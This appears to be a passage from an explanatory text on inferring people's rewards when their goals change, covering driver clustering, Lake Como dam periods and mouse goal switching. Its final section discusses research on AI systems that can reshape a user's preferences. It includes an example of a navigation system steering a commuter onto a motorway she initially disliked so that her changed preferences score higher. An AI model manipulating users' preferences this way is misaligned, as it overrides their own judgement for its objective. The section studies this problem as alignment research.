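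In these networks, the influence of colour is a weight multiplied by a gate, and training pushes the gate towards zero unless colour proves useful. While the gate is at 0.01, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises the influence only from 0.001 to 0.01. The network can therefore learn about colour long before its behaviour changes. A sudden change in behaviour is compatible with gradient learning, but it makes the gradient difficult to recover from behaviour.

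Suppose the commuter takes a shortcut half the time, then notices a sign that makes it easier to use and starts taking it 90 per cent of the time. The log-odds of taking it rise by 2.2. An observer who treats this as one gradient step with α = 1 divides 2.2 by the starting sensitivity of 0.25 and infers that the shortcut is worth 8.8 units more than the other road. If he ignored the change and treated her later behaviour as a Boltzmann expert's with β = 1, he would infer a difference of 2.2.

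One way to avoid these errors is to measure a person's learning rule in a task where the observer controls the reward, then use that rule to infer her reward elsewhere. *ATLAS* (2026) automates the measurement for simulated agents in bandit problems. It generates several candidate learning rules, designs the experiment where their predictions differ most, runs it, and uses the results to generate better candidates. But the measured rule is useful only if the person learns the same way in both tasks. In Geadah and Pillow's mice, even the order in which the patterns appeared changed how learning rates developed.

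## Goals that differ between people or change over time

Suppose someone chooses between A and B 20 times, picking A nine times in the first ten trials and once in the last ten. An observer who fits a single Boltzmann reward with β = 1 sees ten choices of each and concludes that she is indifferent, with a log-likelihood of 20 ln 0.5 = −13.9. If he fits the two halves separately, he finds that she preferred A by 2.2 units in the first half and B by 2.2 units in the second, and the log-likelihood rises to −6.5. The arithmetic is the same if the halves come from two different people.

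Splitting the data never makes the best fit worse, because the observer can always give both halves the same reward. Dividing the record into 20 periods of one choice each would even fit perfectly, but it would imply an infinitely strong preference every time. The observer therefore needs to penalise each extra period. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations from the log-likelihood for each extra parameter, or 1.5 for these 20 choices. A second period adds two parameters, its reward and its starting point, so it has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 3. Splitting the record in half improves it by 7.4. A person who is indifferent throughout makes the same choice in her first three trials one time in four, but treating those three as a separate period improves the log-likelihood by only about 2 if her other choices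 are evenly mixed, which is too little to justify the split.

Pooling can still work when people differ only slightly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study demonstrators whose linear rewards are random variations on a shared one. They show that matching feature expectations produces a policy that is approximately optimal for the shared reward. This setting may describe drivers who differ a little in how much they value comfort, but not drivers with opposite priorities.

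### Grouping people by what they want

Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids pooling, but it works badly when each person provides only a few recordings. Ramponi and colleagues therefore extended Σ-GIRL to groups of people who share a reward. Σ-GIRL selects reward weights to make the policy gradient small relative to its sampling noise. In the extension, the observer must know who made each recording and how many groups there are.

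He needs the groups to fit the rewards and the rewards to form the groups. Expectation-maximisation starts with a guess and alternates between the two. The first step calculates z, the probability that each person belongs to each group. If the commuter's recordings are four times as probable under the speed group's reward as under the comfort group's, and the groups are equally common, her probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The second step refits the weights ωⱼ of each group j to everyone's recordings:

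minimise Σᵢ zᵢⱼ nᵢ gᵢⱼᵀ Cᵢⱼ⁻¹ gᵢⱼ, where gᵢⱼ = ∇ψᵢ ωⱼ

Here nᵢ is the number of recordings from person i, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of that person's gradient. The commuter's recordings therefore count four times as much towards the speed group's reward as towards the comfort group's. The two steps repeat until the results stop changing, but a different starting guess can produce different groups.

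Researchers tested this on ten people driving on simulated three-lane motorways. Each person made 50 recordings of 40 seconds each. An automatic controller handled speed and safe distances, so the drivers only decided when to change lanes. The reward penalised staying out of a free right-hand lane, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front.

| Drivers in group | Weight on free right lane | Weight on lane changes | Weight on distance in front | Behaviour |
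|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Keep right and overtake slow cars |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | Keep up speed and rarely use the right lane |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Moves right as soon as possible |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | Keeps right but rarely changes lanes |

A lane change adds 30 penalty units, and each tenth of a second beside a free right lane adds one. Ignoring discounting, the last driver considers one lane change as bad as leaving the right lane free for about 13 seconds. The other penalties already discourage needless lane changes, which also slow the driver or leave the right lane free, so the zeros for the first two groups do not show that those drivers like weaving between lanes.

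Grouping the drivers by their average feature totals produced different groups. The three who kept right were grouped with two of the fast drivers, and another fast driver was in a group by herself. Policies cloned from one driver often failed to predict the other drivers in the same reward group. We would expect this if people pursue the same goal in different ways, but the failures could also occur because the reward groups were wrong.

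Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the researchers trained a new policy on each group's reward and compared that policy with the drivers. The new policy generally scored best, and the group's own drivers came close. But in the group of five, training failed and the new policy scored worst.

The result for the driver who always moves right needs particular caution. All the weight fell on one feature, and the researchers warn that poorly chosen features usually produce such extreme weights. Neither driver in the single-person groups ever moved left, so their recordings also contain no examples of what moving left would have brought them.

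The researchers then applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to study why people retweet. They collected 468,304 tweets from these accounts and the 5,745 accounts they followed. The features were the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of recent retweets and the time since the last one.

One group of four accounts put 0.56 of its weight on popularity and 0.44 on time. A group of six put 0.65 on time and divided the rest between the other features. The last group, also of four, put 0.78 on popularity and consisted mostly of commercial accounts, including bots and companies. The method received no information about who owned the accounts, so this overlap gives the grouping some independent support.

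The weights are harder to interpret. As the researchers define it, the time feature rises with the gap since the last retweet, so a positive weight should mean that a person prefers longer gaps. They interpret it that way for the group of six, but in the first group they interpret a positive weight as a wish to retweet often. They also had no record of which posts each person saw, and assumed that each person saw a random 1 per cent of the posts from the accounts they followed. Many of the recorded decisions not to retweet may therefore concern posts the person never saw.

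### Finding the dates when a goal changed

The same procedure could group one person's recordings from many years, but it might put 1950, 1973 and 1990 in one group and the years between them in another. If goals change only occasionally, it makes more sense to look for unbroken periods. Another extension, NS-Σ-GIRL, does this when the number of periods is known.

Let c(u,t) be the cost of explaining years u + 1 to t with a single reward, measured as minus the log-likelihood of the estimated gradients. The lowest cost of dividing the first t years into j periods is

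Cⱼ(t) = min over u of [ Cⱼ₋₁(u) + c(u,t) ]

The formula uses dynamic programming. For each possible start of the last period, it combines that period with the best division of the earlier years, which the observer has already computed. There are 635,376 ways to divide 65 years into five periods, but only 2,145 different stretches of consecutive years, so the observer solves at most 2,145 IRL problems.

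The 65 years of records, from 1946 to 2010, come from the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy. Its operator decides each day how much water to release. Farmers downstream want the lake to store snowmelt for the summer, but a full lake can flood the city of Como. The features measured unmet water demand, flood risk and drought risk, and each year counted as one trajectory.

With a single reward for the whole record, the weights were 0.47 on floods, 0.34 on demand and 0.19 on drought. An earlier analysis of the best achievable compromises supports this result, finding that the operator made nearly efficient decisions and accepted large water shortages in exchange for very good flood control.

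When the data are divided into five periods, the first two, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, favour flood control. From 1960 to 1988, demand had the largest weight, 0.47, compared with 0.33 for floods. From 1989 to 2002, the weight on floods was 0.94. From 2003 to 2010, drought had a weight of 0.59 and demand 0.41, and floods had none. The researchers connect the change in 1989 to the flood of 1987, the highest on record, and the change in 2003 to the extreme droughts of 2003, 2005 and 2006.

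These matches are encouraging because the method used no information about the events. But the researchers chose the number of periods partly because the result was easy to interpret. The fit improved a lot from one period to two and more slowly after that, which suggested four or five periods. They used their knowledge of the lake to settle on five. They also ask why the flood-control period began in 1989 when the flood was in 1987, and they caution that the results depend heavily on the choice of features.

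### Goals that come and go

An animal's goals can change many times within one recording, and old goals can return, as when a thirsty animal looks for water, drinks, explores and later becomes thirsty again. In 2015, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* allowed several rewards within one trajectory and learned the probabilities of moving between them. Other methods also inferred the number of rewards from the data. According to Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, these methods often created redundant goals and switched rapidly among them.

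Ashwood, Jha and Pillow took a different approach in 2022 with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), in which goals drift. The reward at time t is a mixture of a few fixed maps:

rₜ(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Each map u assigns a reward to every location. One map might give a high reward at the water and another at home. The weights α follow a random walk with small Gaussian steps, so an animal's weight on the water map can fall gradually as it drinks. DIRL extends maximum-entropy IRL and computes a table with a value for every state. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) points out that relying on this table makes DIRL unsuitable for animals that move freely through continuous space.

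Zhu and colleagues think animals switch between distinct goals instead of blending them. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes that each action is Boltzmann-rational under one of K rewards and that the current reward determines the probabilities of the next one. Expectation-maximisation again alternates between estimating which goal was active at each moment and fitting the rewards.

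For example, suppose the commuter pulls out 90 per cent of the time when she wants speed and 20 per cent of the time when she wants comfort, and has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the same goal from one decision to the next. If both goals are equally likely at first and she pulls out, the probability that she wants speed rises to 82 per cent. If she pulls out again, it rises to 94 per cent. If she then stays behind a lorry, it falls to 53 per cent. HIQL also uses later actions to revise these estimates, so if she pulls out the next five times, staying behind the lorry looks more like a slip than a change of goal.

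Zhu and colleagues first tested HIQL on a simulated agent that headed for a destination and sometimes gave up after hitting a barrier. HIQL predicted the agent's actions better than DIRL, but they had designed the agent to switch goals abruptly. HIQL also predicted better when both methods used only one reward, so some of its advantage came from how it fits a reward rather than how it models switching.

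They also report better predictions than DIRL for real mice in a labyrinth, and conclude that step-like changes describe animals' goals better than smooth ones. The prediction results alone are not strong evidence for this, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Allowing larger steps in DIRL's random walk made little difference in the simulation.

Ten thirsty mice explored a labyrinth of 127 junctions and other locations in the dark for seven hours. They could drink at one end point, but only once every 90 seconds, so that location was worth a lot to a mouse that had waited and nothing to one that had just drunk. HIQL's switching probabilities depend only on the current goal, so they cannot represent this 90-second limit.

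SWIRL, a later method, lets the choice of goal depend on recent history, but researchers must add that history to the state by hand. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), or PRISM, learns how much history matters. On unseen data from mice in a labyrinth, its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per action, PRISM assigned the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52 per cent and SWIRL 48 per cent. One of PRISM's recovered goals had no dominant destination and looked like exploration. The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicts the mice's moves, but nobody can check whether the recovered rewards match what the mice wanted.

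### Few switches or shared features

When the reward can change at every step, many sequences of rewards can explain the same behaviour, so Shehab and colleagues look for the sequence with the fewest changes. They assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator who acts for a fixed number of steps.

Their algorithm works backwards. It extends the last period as far back as a single reward can explain the behaviour, starts a new period there, and repeats. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches, and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Unlike the Lake Como analysis, it does not need the number of periods in advance. A real person may have changed her mind more often than this minimum.

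In a grid with 25 squares, the true reward changed five times over 50 time steps. The algorithm found every change when given the exact policy, but it needed a very large amount of data when working from recorded behaviour.

| Recorded trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The algorithm has to estimate separate action probabilities for each square at each time step, and it then accepts any reward that fits within the margin of error. If the 200,000 trajectories were spread evenly over the squares, the log-probability of an action taken 20 per cent of the time would have a margin of about ±0.14. The changes in reward ranged from zero to a maximum of between 0.1 and 0.4, so many of them would be smaller than the margin. With eight million trajectories, the margin would fall to about 0.02. Someone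 observing a person will not have data on this scale, so they would need to combine time steps or assume more about the policy.

Like DIRL, Shehab and colleagues' other approach assumes that a few features explain all the rewards, but it does not require the features' weights to change smoothly. It puts the rewards for each time step in a column of a table. If the reward only combines a wish for water and a wish to go home, every column is a mixture of the same two columns, and the table has rank two. Finding the lowest-rank table is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the table's singular values, which is a convex problem.

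Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent whose interest in home and water followed a random walk. The method recovered both features, while DIRL produced a reasonable but noisier version. However, DIRL had far fewer demonstrations because it was too slow to process as many. Shehab and colleagues also aligned their recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which an observer of a real person could not do.

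They then changed the grid by adding barriers or sticky squares and computed new policies from the recovered rewards. The figures below are the log-likelihoods of trajectories from the truly optimal policy, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward used to compute the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Shared features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
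| DIRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

Modelling change did not always help. DIRL did worse than a single fixed reward in the grid with barriers, although the fixed-reward method was given the true features. The comparison used the agent's exact policy as input, so the table does not show how well these rewards would transfer if they were learned from a realistic number of recordings.

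### Following a reward as it jumps

A household robot must detect changes in its owner's goals without waiting for years of recordings. It can update its estimate of those goals after every observation, as in Li and Burdick's online method. A larger step size lets the estimate adapt faster but makes it more sensitive to noise.

An observer can keep an estimate p̂ of how often someone picks A. After each choice, he moves p̂ a fraction μ of the distance to 1 if she picked A, or to 0 if she picked B. If she switches from picking A 90 per cent of the time to 10 per cent, his estimate falls below 50 per cent after about seven choices on average with μ = 0.1, and after 69 with μ = 0.01. But while her preference is stable, chance moves the estimate by about seven percentage points with μ = 0.1 and only two with μ = 0.01. In general, dividing μ by 100 makes the noise about ten times smaller and the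 delay about 100 times longer.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses the passive Langevin algorithm, which reconstructs learners' expected return from their noisy gradient steps, when that return changes over time. The return jumps at random among a finite number of functions, and the observer does not know when it jumps or how likely a jump is. The analysis describes the algorithm's behaviour as the observer's step size becomes very small.

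If the return jumps much less often than the algorithm makes updates of comparable size, the algorithm behaves as if the return were constant. If jumps are much more frequent, it follows the average of all the returns, weighted by how often each applies. A commuter who wants speed on 30 per cent of mornings and comfort on the others would appear to want a fixed 30:70 mixture of speed and comfort every day. If the two rates are similar, the algorithm's movements switch when the return does.

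Even in this last case, the observer may not recover each return accurately, because he needs many updates between jumps to measure how long the algorithm spends in each region. If the return changes before the algorithm has explored it, his record will mix several returns. Krishnamurthy's theorem describes the limiting movements but does not bound this error.

### What else could explain the change

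After 1987, the Lake Como operator may have come to care more about floods, or he may only have realised that they were more likely than he had thought. Methods that fit a new reward to each period represent either change as a change in the reward.

A change in someone's goals can produce the same behaviour as a change in their beliefs. Suppose a commuter chooses between a side road and a motorway that is 20 minutes faster when clear and 20 minutes slower when congested. She used to take the motorway 80 per cent of the time, believing that it was clear on 90 per cent of days and valuing each minute at 0.087. Now she takes it 60 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the value she places on a minute may have fallen to 0.025, or she may now believe that the motorway is clear on 62 per cent of days. An observer could distinguish these explanations by offering her a toll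 road that always saves ten minutes, because her choice would depend on how she values time but not on her beliefs about the motorway.

A change in circumstances can also look like a change of reward if the features have the wrong form. Suppose the dam operator's penalty for a water shortage is proportional to the square of the shortage. An extra unit of shortage is then twice as bad when the shortage is 20 as when it is 10. If the observer's feature is linear in the shortage, the operator's weight on demand will appear to double when a dry decade raises typical shortages from 10 to 20, even though his reward is the same. A drying climate could therefore account for part of the shift that the analysis found after 2003.

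The operator may also have been learning. The Lake Como researchers suggest this for 1946–1959, when he was trying different policies on a new dam. But Σ-GIRL assumes that he was already acting optimally in each period, so it may have treated his early mistakes as preferences.

An observer who can follow each update is more likely to tell learning from a new goal, because a gradient learner's updates should all fit one reward while her goal stays the same. The beginner on the motorway first changed her readiness to pull out by 0.05 and how far ahead she watches by 0.35, which gave weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on comfort. If the feature gradients and learning rate stay the same and her next changes are 0.15 and 0.25, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. No single reward explains both updates exactly, which suggests a new goal, but only if she adjusts both habits at the same rate. If those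 rates can vary, her old reward also explains the second update.

Another difficulty is that a reward that seems to change can be a fixed reward that depends on a state the model omits. For example, an observer can say that a mouse in the labyrinth switches between wanting water and wanting to explore, or that it always has the same reward, in which the value of water depends on its thirst and the time since its last drink. If thirst follows the same course as the supposed switches, both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

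The difference matters when the researcher intervenes. Giving the mouse water outside the labyrinth should make it less interested in the drinking place if thirst is the missing state, but should have no effect if its goals switch independently of thirst. For a person, the missing state might be tiredness or a deadline. An observer who can measure that state may not need a changing reward.

### When the assistant can change the goal

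So far the observer has only watched. A navigation system that infers the commuter's reward and then chooses her routes can also change what she likes, for example by making her used to the motorway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's current reward to the state. If ω stands for that reward, the transition probabilities are

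P(s′, ω′ | s, ω, a)

where a is the system's action. The system's choice of route can therefore affect both where she is next and what she will want next. Even if the system knows every ω perfectly, someone still has to decide which one should be used to judge a whole sequence of events.

In this example, the commuter initially values a month on the side road at 5 and a month on the motorway at 2. If the system sends her along the motorway for a month, she then values the motorway at 8 and the side road at 3. Otherwise her preferences don't change. The table compares four months on each road.

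| Reward that counts | Side road | Motorway | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she has each month | 20 | 26 | The system gains by giving her preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The one she had at the start | 20 | 8 | The system ignores changes of mind that she has good reasons for |
| The one she has at the end | 20 | 32 | The system gains even more by changing her, because her new preferences also justify the first month |
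| The one she would have had without the system | 20 | 8 | Nobody can observe it, and preferences can also change for the worse without the system |

Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. In the first row, a system that maximises the commuter's satisfaction over four months will put her on the motorway, although she would object at the start.

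Planning only one month ahead removes the incentive in this example, because the side road is better in the first month. But a short-sighted system can still change people by accident. If the first month on the motorway were worth 6, the system would choose it and change her preferences. Short-sightedness also rules out useful plans whose benefits take longer to appear.

Another option is to maximise her satisfaction each month while forbidding the system to influence how her preferences develop. This again requires knowing how they would have developed without the system, and it rules out changes she would welcome, such as coming to enjoy driving after lessons she dreaded.

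The system could also let her choose which of her rewards it should follow. She might choose her considered preferences over the ones she has after a bad day. That respects her judgement, but a system that can change what she wants may also be able to change which preferences she endorses.

The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if, under every reward she might come to have, the result is at least as good as not acting. It would keep her on the side road, since her original preferences count against the motorway. It would also prevent the driving lessons if she objects to them at the start, even if she would be glad of them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which reward counts and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too risk-averse.
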